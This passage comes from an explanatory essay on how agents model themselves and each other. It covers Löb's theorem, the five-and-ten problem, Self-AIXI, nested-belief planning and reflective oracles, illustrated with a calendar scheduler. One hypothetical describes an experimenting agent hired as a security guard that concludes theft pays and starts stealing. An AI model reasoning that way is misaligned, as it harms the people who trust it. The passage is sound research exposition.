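MacKay's argument is strongest for predictions that describe the brain's full state. A narrower prediction, such as "He won't eat the menu", is likely to be right whether or not the man believes it. The scheduler can also safely predict that it won't delete the whole calendar, unless someone has given it a rule triggered by that prediction.

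A full self-description doesn't remove the problem and can even help to create it. Suppose someone claims to have solved Alan Turing's halting problem by writing a checker that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that obtains its own text, gives it to the checker, and then runs forever if the checker predicts it will stop, or stops if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker is wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about all programs. Svozil uses this result to separate determinism from predictability, since a machine can follow fixed rules and have a complete description of them without being able to predict everything it will do.

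Time is a more ordinary obstacle. If the scheduler predicts the result of a 40-minute search by running the search, the prediction takes at least 40 minutes. To predict sooner, it needs a shortcut, such as a record of which slots it usually picks, and the shortcut may give the wrong answer.

### The soundness of its own reasoning

A system's reasoning is sound if everything it proves is true. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent formal system T whose proofs a computer can check and which includes enough arithmetic to describe those proofs. Such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 is more general. Write □P for "T proves P". Then:

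$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box P\rightarrow P),\ \text{then } T\vdash P$$

T can prove "if T can prove P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. If T could prove "if T can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

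Suppose the scheduler deletes a meeting only after proving in T that the deletion is safe. The office plans to install a new version that follows the same rule with the same T, and the present scheduler has to prove that the new version will delete only what is safe. The new version will have a proof in T before each deletion, so the present scheduler needs to show, for each possible deletion, that if T proves it safe, it is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for deletions that T can already prove safe, so it can't give general approval to decisions it hasn't checked. It could prove that a version with weaker axioms is trustworthy, but that version could approve only a still weaker one. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. The scheduler faces it even if nobody changes the software, because its own reasoning next week will also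 use T.

The obstacle applies to an agent that demands proof. A scheduler that accepts good evidence can see from its record that 10,000 earlier proofs of safety led to no harmful deletions, and conclude that the next proof is very probably right. A system's proof of its own soundness would offer little reassurance, since an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own soundness. Löb's theorem also causes problems when an agent reasons about what it will choose, as in the five-and-ten problem.

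### What a self-description can leave out

The scheduler can still have a useful self-description if it gives up some detail. One way is to compress its state into a summary, such as "12 requests are waiting". A summary c is good enough to predict its own future if any two states s and s′ with the same summary, given the same new input x, also have the same summary at the next step:

$$c(s)=c(s')\ \Rightarrow\ c(F(s,x))=c(F(s',x))$$

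Here F gives the next state. If the scheduler handles one request a minute, the number waiting next minute depends only on how many are waiting now and how many arrive. The summary is then enough to predict the length of the queue, but not which meeting will move. If some requests take three minutes, it isn't enough to predict the length either, and the scheduler would also have to record how much work is left on the current request.

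Compression can also hide the source of a change. Fields and colleagues give the example of the gene networks that control a cell. These networks receive only a coarse summary of the cell's state, so they can't distinguish external changes from those the cell produces itself. Likewise, if the scheduler's summary rises from 12 requests to 20, the scheduler can't determine whether Dana or one of its own background rules sent the extra eight.

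The scheduler can describe one part of itself exactly and omit the rest, instead of summarising everything. It could keep the full text and current settings of its rebooking rule and use them to predict what the rule will do after any cancellation. But it would miss the effects of whatever it left out, so its prediction would fail if the planner overrode the rule. With a much thinner description, a system recognises only what is foreign and treats everything else as part of itself. Fields and colleagues point out that immune systems and intrusion-detection software work roughly this way. This may be enough to repel an intruder, but it doesn't help predict what the system will do.

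The scheduler can also describe an earlier state of itself. Minsky argued that a machine can't analyse every step in full as it performs it, because it would never get past the first. Given enough memory, though, it could examine every detail of a state it had recorded earlier. A snapshot of eight gigabytes of memory takes another eight gigabytes to store, and it starts to go out of date as soon as the scheduler resumes work.

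A system can watch itself more closely by working more slowly. Minsky compared this to someone learning to read music, who looks up the rule for each note and so can examine the next step before taking it. With practice, the musician plays faster and stops consulting the rules. Fields and colleagues add that skilled musicians and athletes can reflect on a performance afterwards, but trying to do so during the performance makes it clumsy.

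If the scheduler keeps a midnight snapshot and a log of every input since then, it can reconstruct its later states by replaying the log. If a spare processor starts the replay at 8 a.m. and runs at twice the original speed, it reaches the scheduler's 8 a.m. state at noon and catches up with the present at 4 p.m. The replay can catch up only because the snapshot and the log leave out the spare processor.

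## Choosing an action when the chooser is in the model

Suppose the scheduler has to decide whether to leave the Leeds meeting on Thursday or move it to Tuesday. The obvious method is to predict the result of each action and choose the action with the better result. But if the scheduler also has a self-description good enough to work out that it will leave the meeting on Thursday, it has to predict the result of moving the meeting even though its own world model implies that it won't.

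The usual formula for conditional probability breaks down here:

$$P(\text{Dana is pleased}\mid\text{move})=\frac{P(\text{pleased and move})}{P(\text{move})}=\frac{0}{0}$$

Demski and Garrabrant point out that a standard Bayesian agent can hardly avoid this problem. Such an agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a given program outputs on a given input. If it knows its own program and input, it knows its action before it has compared the options. Real agents can't work out everything that follows from what they know, but they can run into the same problem whenever they deduce what they will do.

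### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the universe is a short program that sets U equal to A. The agent knows this program and its own, which works as follows:

1. Spend some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
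2. If the search finds a proof with x greater than y, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

If the search is long enough, it succeeds and the agent takes the five-dollar bill, even though the ten is worth more.

Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0", and write □P for "P is provable", as in Löb's theorem. The argument has seven steps:

1. Assume that P is provable.
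2. The agent's search will then find a proof of P. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent takes the five, and A = 5.
3. The universe sets U equal to A, so U = 5. The first half of P is true.
4. Since A = 5, the statement "A = 10" is false. In logic, an "if … then" sentence with a false first part is true whatever its second part says. The second half of P is therefore true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning used only the text of the two programs, which the agent knows, so the agent's theory can prove □P → P.
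6. By Löb's theorem, the theory can then prove P, with no assumption.
7. The agent finds this proof and takes the five.

The forum post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* goes through a version of the proof line by line, and another, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, questions whether the argument is valid. Step 2 follows from the agent's program, which the agent can read and which takes the five whenever it finds such a proof. The step may look suspicious because a proof about what the agent does causes the agent to do it. It also requires the proof to be short enough for the search to reach. A time limit alone does not prevent the problem, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources.

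Every step is valid, and P is true. The agent can also prove "if A = 10 then U = 10", which doesn't contradict P, because the two sentences together imply only that A is not 10. The mistake is in the agent's decision rule, which treats "if A = 10 then U = 0" as a prediction of what would happen if the agent took the ten. The sentence means only that either the agent doesn't take the ten or it gets nothing, which is true because the agent doesn't take the ten.

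Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More experience won't correct the error, because the agent takes the five, receives five dollars as predicted, and never sees what it would have received by taking the ten.

People also make odd predictions about things they know they won't do. Someone who knows they will take the ten might say, "I'd have to be blind to take the five." That prediction is harmless because it is about the worse option, whereas the five-and-ten agent makes its absurd prediction about the better one.

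### Changing the search, adding noise and experimenting

The agent needs a proof to take the five but takes the ten by default. An agent that treated the bills equally would search for proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one that gave a value for both. In the simple universe it would take the ten, because the correct values have a very short proof. But if the universe were a complicated program that did the same thing, a correct proof would have to deal with complications that a spurious proof could bypass. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the shortest proof would then be spurious.

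Another common suggestion is that no agent can be completely sure what it will do, because its hardware might fail. This removes the division by zero but doesn't make the predictions sensible. Suppose the scheduler would move the Leeds meeting only if its memory failed, which has a probability of one in a thousand, and a memory failure would also wipe half the calendar. The conditional probability is now well defined:

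$$P(\text{calendar wiped}\mid\text{move})=\frac{0.001}{0.001}=1$$

The scheduler concludes that moving the meeting would be a disaster and leaves it alone, which keeps the estimate as it is.

The scheduler could instead force itself to try each action occasionally at random, which Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration. After moving a few meetings this way, it would find that moving them doesn't ruin the calendar. The scheduler must not be able to predict when it is about to experiment, or it could treat the experiments as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Another drawback is that some of the actions it tries will be bad.

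A subtler drawback is that an experiment shows what happens when the agent does something unpredictably, and doing the same thing as a policy may have different results. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that experiments this way applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A theft that happens only as a random experiment might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or saw it as a one-off. If the applicant concluded that theft pays and began to steal regularly, the interviewer would find it far less trustworthy.

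### Leaving one's own choice open

A more direct remedy is to leave the agent's self-description out of the calculation when it makes a choice. McDermott, in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, a chapter of his book *Mind and Mechanism*, explains why a designer might want this. A robot stands next to a bomb with a lit fuse. In the robot's model, the symbol R refers to the robot and B to the bomb. The robot has no plans to move, so it predicts from the model that R will be destroyed. The robot has a standing order to replace its plans whenever it predicts damage to itself, so it makes a new plan and rolls away.

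The robot's actions all have causes, including its model's prediction. McDermott argues that the model can't represent the prediction's role because the prediction is the model's own output. If the robot tried to predict R by simulating it on a faster processor, the simulated R would also look for a faster processor. The robot can conclude only that R will be destroyed if it stays and will survive if it leaves. McDermott therefore thinks the model must treat R's actions as "still being solved for" and mark R as exempt from causal laws, though it can treat everything else as caused.

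He goes too far in claiming that the robot would need a complete model of itself and that such a model is incoherent. A program can contain its own full text, and the robot doesn't need a full simulation to predict its next move. It could reason that it has a standing order to avoid damage and will therefore roll away.

Predicting that R will roll away would cause a different problem. The model would no longer predict any damage, so the standing order would never take effect and the robot would stay beside the bomb. The robot is safer ignoring any forecast of its own choice, even one it could easily make. Ignoring such forecasts also solves the five-and-ten problem. An agent that treats A as open can set A to 10 in the universe program, see that U comes out as 10, and take the ten.

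McDermott also offers this as an account of free will. He defines a system as having free will if it makes decisions using causal models in which the symbols for itself are exempt from causality. Such a system will believe its decisions are undetermined, although they have causes like everything else. He thinks people fit this definition and that many other mammals probably do too.

One objection is that this confuses having free will with believing that one has it. McDermott replies that the belief is about being exempt from causal laws, so his definition isn't circular. He accepts a second objection, that his definition has no obvious connection to autonomy or morality, but doubts that there is any better kind of free will. Random physical events wouldn't make anyone free, and he says it is notoriously hard to explain what it means that a decision "might have been otherwise". He would rather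 explain why people have the conviction that they are free than defend it. The account explains the sense of free will more persuasively than it defines free will, since someone who doubts that people are free could accept all of it.

One of McDermott's examples also shows a drawback of the exemption. An alcoholic has decided to drink every previous morning, expects to do so again, and has a drink because deciding seems pointless. McDermott says this man has lost his freedom by ceasing to believe in it. But the man's record is evidence about what he will do tomorrow, and he would be unwise to ignore it when deciding, for example, whether to keep a bottle in the house. It is better for an agent to leave only its present choice open and predict its later ones than to exempt them all.

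### Learning from what one has just done

Once the agent has acted, its records include its own choice, and it has to decide what to learn from that choice. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong, using a game with two boxes. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model that learns from records of the expert will correctly predict that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

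Now the model has to play without knowing where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of one half and picks box 1 at random. If it then treats this choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have become equally certain about box 2 if it had picked that box. The right probability is still one half, because the model's choice didn't depend on where the prize is.

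Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the agent's own actions as interventions. They write do(a) for an action that the agent itself has set, as opposed to one that it has merely observed:

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=1,\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\tfrac12$$

They compare this to an animal's efference copy. They also imagine a fast-food chatbot that generates the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" and then treats its own sentence as information about the menu.

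Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, builds a general agent on this rule. Each of its hypotheses is a program p that gives probabilities both to the agent's actions a and to the observations o that follow. Write w(p) for the prior and hₖ for the history before step k. If the agent counted its own actions as evidence, the posterior would be:

$$w(p\mid h)\;\propto\;w(p)\prod_k p(a_k\mid h_k)\,p(o_k\mid h_k,a_k)$$

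Ortega's agent leaves out the first factor in the product:

$$w(p\mid h)\;\propto\;w(p)\prod_k p(o_k\mid h_k,a_k)$$

Suppose the scheduler takes over from Dana's former assistant, who knew whether she preferred Tuesday or Thursday for client meetings and chose that day 80% of the time. The scheduler has studied the assistant's records from several jobs but doesn't know which day Dana prefers, so it gives each day a 50% chance of being her preference. It picks each meeting day at random, with the probability it thinks the assistant would have picked that day. While Dana is on holiday and sees nothing, the scheduler picks Thursday three times. When she returns, she looks at one of these meetings and objects. She would object with probability 0.1 if she preferred Thursdays and 0.5 if she preferred Tuesdays. The table shows the scheduler's probability that Dana prefers Thursdays.

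| After | Own choices count as evidence | Own choices are interventions |
|---|---|---|
| No choices | 50% | 50% |
| One Thursday | 80% | 50% |
| Two Thursdays | 94% | 50% |
| Three Thursdays | 98% | 50% |
| Dana's objection | 93% | 17% |

In the middle column, the scheduler becomes almost certain about Dana before it hears from her, and her objection then barely changes its estimate. The error also reinforces itself, because the scheduler counts each Thursday it picks as further evidence. Its probability of picking Thursday rises from 50% at the start to 68% after one Thursday and 76% after two.

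Ortega describes an even clearer case, in which two hypotheses agree about how the world responds and differ only in the actions they predict, so no observation could favour one over the other. An agent that treated its own actions as evidence would still shift its belief towards whichever hypothesis better predicted them.

Treating actions as interventions also has a drawback, because the agent has to know what causes what. If Dana had no preference at first and grew used to whichever day the scheduler chose, the scheduler's choice of Thursday would be a good reason to think that she now prefers Thursdays. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about the boxes. If the choice of box came first and determined where the prize went, the agent could infer the prize's location from do(a) as well.

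The agent also can't learn how to act from having acted. If two hypotheses agree about every response but recommend different days, the scheduler's own bookings will never separate them, so it needs someone to show it the right day sometimes. Ortega's theorem covers a setting in which a biased coin decides, for each gap in the record, whether the world fills it in or the agent has to. The agent must settle on its answer before it knows which. The total expected divergence between its answers and the world's is then at most:

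$$r\,\ln\frac{1}{w(p^*)}$$

Here p\* is the program that describes the world correctly, and r is the highest odds that a gap is assigned to the agent. If a fair coin assigns the gaps, r is 1. If p\* also has a prior of one in a thousand, the total is at most about 6.9 however long the agent runs, so the agent can make only a finite number of large errors. The guarantee depends on the agent not knowing which gaps are assigned to it. If Dana's examples always arrived in a different format from her requests, the scheduler might predict the examples well and still handle the requests badly.

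### Predicting oneself and then doing better

An agent can learn about itself from its own actions without treating them as evidence about the world. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such agent, Self-AIXI, as an alternative to AIXI. AIXI assumes that it will always make the best choice, whereas Self-AIXI learns to predict its future choices.

It keeps a set of candidate policies π with probabilities ω, and a set of candidate environments ν with probabilities w. It updates ω on its actions and w on its percepts. Its prediction of its own next action is a weighted average:

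$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_\pi \omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

To evaluate an action, it works out how much discounted reward it can expect if it takes that action now and then behaves as it predicts:

$$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)=\sum_\pi\sum_\nu \omega(\pi\mid h)\,w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

Here ξ is the weighted average of the environments, and Q with the indices π and ν is the value of the action if the agent afterwards follows π in ν. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest total:

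$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

The agent treats its present action as open, as McDermott recommends, but predicts its later ones. When its choice differs from what it predicted, it records the choice, which improves its next prediction.

Suppose the scheduler can book a small room now, which is worth 3, or hold a large one that it has to confirm tomorrow. The large room is worth 10 if the scheduler confirms and −2 if it doesn't. AIXI would assume that it will confirm, so it would hold the large room. If Self-AIXI thinks it will confirm with probability 0.6, it values the large room at 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2 and holds it too. The next day confirming is clearly better, so it confirms and raises its estimate of its own reliability. But if it starts with a probability of 0.3, it values the large room at only 1.6 and books the small one. It then never gets the chance to confirm,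 so it may never find out that it underrated itself. Like the five-and-ten agent, it avoids the better option because of a false belief, and its choice keeps that belief from being tested.

Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's expected performance nevertheless approaches AIXI's over time. The action it chooses is always at least as good as the average over the actions it predicts. As it learns to predict its own choices, the difference between the two shrinks to zero, so it can no longer gain by changing a single action. They also show that a policy with no such gains left is close to the best possible, but only if it is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, its predicted behaviour must not be much worse in situations that other actions would lead to than in those it reaches. The large room breaks this condition if the scheduler starts at 0.3. Catt and colleagues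 conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in exotic cases.

The proof also requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among its candidates, so that it has a grain of truth about itself. This is hard to arrange because the policy depends on the whole list of candidates. Wyeth and Hutter say that reflective oracles make it easy. These are idealised devices that answer questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the same device. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses a reflective oracle to construct a class of policies that contains a good predictor of every policy in the class.

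Self-AIXI is as uncomputable as AIXI, but Catt and colleagues compared rough approximations of the two. The self-predicting version did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

### Learning the value of being oneself

Self-AIXI still has to work out what each candidate policy would achieve. That is difficult when an action would change the agent, such as moving it to a faster processor. A scheduler on a slow processor can't calculate in time what it would do on a faster one. Hibbard (2014), in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, proposes that the agent learn from its record how well things went after each kind of action, where those outcomes include the effects of its own behaviour.

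Let u(hⱼ) be the utility of the history up to step j, a number between 0 and 1, and let γ be a discount factor. For every past action aᵢ, the agent calculates how things have gone from then until the present step t:

$$ov_i=\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

The denominator scales the result up to what an endless run of similar utilities would give, so that recent and older actions are comparable. Suppose γ is one half, and the scheduler once restarted on a faster processor, after which the next three utilities were 0, 1 and 1. The sum is 0.75 and the denominator is 0.875, so the restart scores about 0.86. An action followed by 0.4 three times scores 0.8, which is lower, even though the restart made the scheduler useless for one step.

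The agent adds these scores to its observations, as though they were something else it had seen. It then looks for a program that explains the expanded history h′, preferring short programs and good fits, and uses that program to predict the score r of each possible next action:

$$v(h_t a)=\sum_r r\;\rho(ov=r\mid h'_t\,a)$$

The agent takes the action with the highest v. It doesn't look further ahead, so it doesn't have to assume what kind of agent it will be later. Hibbard compares this with research on chess programs, which found a relationship between a program's search depth and its strength. Someone who knows that relationship can estimate the strength of a program nobody has built yet.

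The method relies heavily on what the scheduler has done before. If the scheduler has never changed processors, it has to guess the result from similar actions. If it changed only when it was already overloaded, the overload may have caused the low utilities that followed, and the scheduler will undervalue changing unless its history records how busy it was.

Hibbard also points out that defining utility in terms of the agent's learned model of the world can be circular, because the scores then depend on the utilities, the utilities depend on the model, and the model depends on the scores. He avoids this by calculating utility from the model of an earlier time step.

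He also argues that agents don't need the kind of arithmetic that leads to Löb's theorem, because a universe that holds at most 10¹²⁰ bits has only finitely many possible histories and programs. That would block the proof in the five-and-ten problem, but the underlying difficulty would remain. An agent that could settle every question about a finite universe could also work out what it was about to do, and the probability of any outcome given an action it had ruled out would again be zero divided by zero.

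### When an action carries news

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an agent should treat its own action as evidence when it chooses. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that is the strongest evidence of good results. Causal decision theory considers only what the action would cause. Hutter's AIXI is on the causal side because its hypotheses take actions as inputs. Hutter listed one alternative that still seemed possible, which was to treat actions as random variables. The version that Wyeth and Hutter call Joint AIXI predicts actions and percepts as one sequence and is on the evidential side. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the programs that made that action probable.

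Newcomb's problem is the best-known case for the evidential side. An agent can take either a closed box alone or the closed box and a visible $1,000. Yesterday a predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and agents that take both receive $11,000. A causal theorist answers that the contents of the box are already fixed, so the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both, whatever the box holds. On this view, the predictor rewards irrational agents, but it is still irrational to turn down $1,000. Software could realistically face this problem, because anyone with a copy of the scheduler can run it in advance and see what it does.

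The causal side's argument is strongest when an action and a bad result share a cause. Suppose the office server fails after 30% of emergency backups but on only 1% of other days, because people run emergency backups when the disk starts to grind. An agent that scheduled backups by looking only at these figures would avoid them to keep the server healthy. The evidential side replies that the agent can hear the disk, or at least read its error count. Once it has taken the grinding into account, its decision to run a backup gives it no further evidence about the disk. Ortega and colleagues confirm that conditioning and intervening give the same answer in their game if the player can see where the prize is.

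A careful evidential agent could also avoid the mistake about Dana's Thursdays. The figure of 80% described the assistant, who knew Dana's preference. The scheduler doesn't know it, so a correct self-description would give Thursday the same probability under both hypotheses. That factor would then cancel, and the posterior would stay at 50%. The drift came from using a description of somebody else as a self-description. Ortega's rule protects an agent from this mistake even when its self-description is poor, which is a strong practical argument for systems that learn by imitating people. The two approaches therefore differ in fewer environments than the dispute might suggest:

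| What connects the action with the result | Example | Does it matter whether the action counts as evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the action's effects | Moving a meeting changes Dana's train | No |
| A common cause that the agent can observe | The grinding disk | No |
| A hidden cause that influenced the people it imitates, but not the agent | Dana's preferred day | Yes, unless the agent's self-description is correct |
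| Another system that runs or predicts the agent's program | Newcomb's problem | Yes, even with a correct self-description |

In the last row, the connection is real, and a better self-description would only make it clearer. An agent that doesn't treat its own actions as evidence also misses smaller clues of this kind, such as what its habits suggest about other software from the same developer.

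Wyeth and Hutter describe a compromise that uses hypotheses about actions and percepts together, as joint AIXI does, but updates their weights only on how well they predict percepts. Ortega uses the same update rule. Wyeth and Hutter remark that the resulting mixture seems to give some weight to both decision theories while evaluating them by causal standards. The mixture also gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's own predictor gives it, so it learns the environment in which percepts copy actions, which joint AIXI can fail to learn.

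Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy it would have committed to before it knew its situation. In Newcomb's problem, it would have committed to taking only the closed box, since the predictor would then fill it. By the same reasoning, the would-be security guard should not steal. Demski and Garrabrant consider this an elegant solution for a fairly broad class of problems, but it makes sense only if the earlier agent could foresee every situation it might face. The scheduler, for example, can't have planned for a kind of meeting that nobody had thought of when the office installed it.

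It is also unclear how far an agent's choice extends to systems that resemble it but aren't exact copies. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent should treat exact copies as fully under its control, and that this control drops sharply as the resemblance weakens, but they don't know how to make this precise. Nobody has a formula for how much one scheduler's decision should also count as the decision of another scheduler of the same make with different settings.

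## Agents that model one another

Dana's colleague also has a scheduler, and each morning both programs request a room for ten o'clock. The office has one large room and plenty of small ones. Each scheduler scores 3 for getting the large room and 1 for getting a small one. If both request the large room, the booking system rejects both requests and each scores 0. Neither program can see the other's request before sending its own.

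Let q be the probability that the colleague's scheduler requests the large room. Dana's scheduler gets 3(1 − q) on average by requesting the large room and 1 by requesting a small room, so it should request the large room if q is below 2/3. But the colleague's scheduler makes the same calculation about Dana's. An accurate model of the colleague's scheduler therefore includes its model of Dana's scheduler, which in turn includes a model of the colleague's.

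A program can contain its own full text and the other program's as well. The main difficulty is using these texts to make predictions. If Dana's scheduler runs a copy of the other program to see what it will request, and that copy runs a copy of Dana's scheduler, neither ever finishes. Meulemans and colleagues note that some learning methods avoid this by having an agent estimate how it will influence what other agents learn, but that these methods often implicitly assume the others make no such estimates. That assumption is false whenever two agents of this kind meet.

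### Beliefs nested to a fixed depth

A designer can also stop the regress by choosing how deep it goes. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) does this by extending the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of planning. In a POMDP, an agent can't see the full state of its environment, so it gives each possible state a probability and chooses its actions on that basis. In an interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), the agent is also uncertain about the other agent's beliefs, abilities and preferences.

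*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) defines the levels one at a time. For an agent i that models an agent j, the possible situations at each level are:

$$is_{i,0}=s,\qquad is_{i,\ell}=(s,\;b_{j,\ell-1},\;\theta_j)$$

Here s is the state of the environment, and θⱼ is everything else about j that affects its behaviour, such as its goal. The term b with indices j and ℓ − 1 is j's probability distribution over situations one level down. A level-2 agent therefore has beliefs about the beliefs of a level-1 agent, which has beliefs about a level-0 agent.

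A level-0 scheduler has beliefs only about the rooms and treats rival requests as noise. If someone else has asked for the large room on 30% of mornings, the scheduler expects a payoff of 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 from requesting that room, so it makes the request. A scheduler at each higher level responds to the scheduler one level below.

| Level of Dana's scheduler | What it expects its rival to request | What it requests |
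|---|---|---|
| 0 | No model of a rival | The large room |
| 1 | The large room | A small room |
| 2 | A small room | The large room |
| 3 | The large room | A small room |

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that this avoids a familiar weakness of game theory. The room game has one equilibrium in which Dana's scheduler always takes the large room and another in which its rival does, and the definition of an equilibrium doesn't determine which to expect. An I-POMDP gives a single recommendation. But the recommendation reverses with each level, so its quality depends on how well the scheduler guesses its rival's level.

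The cost also rises quickly. Suppose the scheduler considers m combinations of belief and goal for its rival at each level and solves a separate planning problem for each. Counting its own problem, a level-ℓ scheduler has to solve:

$$1+m+m^2+\cdots+m^{\ell}$$

With ten combinations, the scheduler has 11 problems to solve at level 1, 111 at level 2 and 1,111 at level 3. To interpret its rival's requests, it has to work out how the rival plans, and to plan its own requests, it has to work out what the rival will infer from them. Planning further ahead multiplies the work again. If each morning can turn out in four ways that lead to different beliefs, a five-day plan has 4⁵ = 1,024 branches.

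Researchers have looked for ways to reduce the computation that nested beliefs require. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) replaces the full set of nested beliefs with random samples. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the other agent as though both agents could see the whole state. Under that assumption, neither agent has private beliefs to track, so the planner needs only one policy per level, each a response to the one before. The computation needed for this prediction grows in proportion to the depth of nesting and the planning horizon, and the full method runs in polynomial time. The simplification works best when the agents have good sensors and precise control of their actions.

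Shortcuts don't help when two agents reason at the same depth. A level-2 scheduler assumes that its rival is at level 1. If both are at level 2, both request the large room every morning and get nothing. Each assigns zero probability to the kind of agent it faces, so no amount of evidence can correct the mistake.

### The grain of truth problem

To avoid that mistake, an agent must assign positive probability to what the others really do, a condition called a grain of truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if Bayesian agents in a repeated game meet this condition, see all the moves and always choose the best response to their beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

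The condition is hard to meet because each agent's true behaviour depends on its prior. Suppose each scheduler considers three policies for the other: always request the large room, always request a small one, or alternate. The best response is to watch for a few mornings to work out the other's policy, then request the large room whenever the other won't. But this watchful policy isn't one of the three. If both schedulers add it to their lists, their predictions change. Their best responses may then change too, and the new ones may also be missing from the lists.

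The schedulers need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best responses to the hypotheses in it. Even AIXI's very large set does not meet this requirement, because it leaves out environments that contain another AIXI.

### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A halting oracle, for example, can determine whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. But this oracle doesn't help two equally powerful agents predict each other, because an agent that consults it is no longer an ordinary program. Predicting that agent would take a stronger oracle, and predicting agents that use the stronger oracle would take one stronger still. The result is a hierarchy like the I-POMDP's, with more powerful machines at each level.

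In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a different kind of oracle, called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that consult the same oracle. Each question consists of a machine M, an input and a number p. The oracle answers yes if M outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is smaller. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

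Without the last rule, such an oracle could not exist. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite. The machine outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no, so either definite answer is wrong. The only consistent solution is for the machine to output 1 with probability exactly one half, which happens if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability. Randomising when the probability is exactly one half fills in the jump that left the contrary scheduler without an accurate forecast.

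The same device resolves the room game. Suppose both schedulers run the same program, which queries the oracle on whether the program's own probability of requesting the large room, q, is greater than 2/3. The program requests a small room if the answer is yes and the large room if it is no. If q were above 2/3, the program would always request a small room, so q would be zero. If q were below 2/3, it would always request the large room, so q would be one. Therefore q must be exactly 2/3, with the oracle answering at random and saying no two-thirds of the time. The schedulers lose nothing by acting on these random answers, because both requests are worth 1 on average when q = 2/3. Each scheduler has an accurate description of the other, although they still clash on four mornings in nine.

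Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used reflective oracles to build a set of hypotheses that contains its own best responses. The construction has four steps:

1. Take every environment that a machine with access to the oracle could simulate.
2. Average them, with a positive weight on each. A machine with the oracle can calculate this average.
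3. Find the best policy for an agent with these beliefs. A machine with the oracle can carry out this policy too.
4. Put an agent that follows this policy into an environment from step 1. A machine with the oracle can simulate the result, so it was in the set from the start.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that, for a broad range of weights on these hypotheses, any Bayesian agent that uses them has a grain of truth, even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

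Nobody can build a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues showed that some are limit computable. This means a program could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the oracle's answer, though there would be no way to be sure that it had settled.

Meulemans and colleagues identify a subtler limitation, which is that all the agents have to consult the same oracle. Suppose the two schedulers run different programs that ask about each other. One oracle could consistently give Dana's scheduler the large room every morning, and another could give it to her colleague's. If each scheduler consulted a different oracle, both might request the large room. Part of the agents' agreement therefore comes from the oracle, which fixes one solution before they begin.

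### Reading each other's code

Real programs have no oracle, but they may be able to read each other's code. Suppose each scheduler can mark its requests to the office assistant as normal or urgent. If both mark their requests as normal, both get good service. If only one marks its requests as urgent, they go to the front of the queue and the other's wait longer. If both use the urgent mark, it means nothing and everyone wastes time. The first number in each cell is the payoff to Dana's scheduler, and the second is the payoff to her colleague's.

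| | Colleague's scheduler: normal | Colleague's scheduler: urgent |
|---|---|---|
| **Dana's scheduler: normal** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
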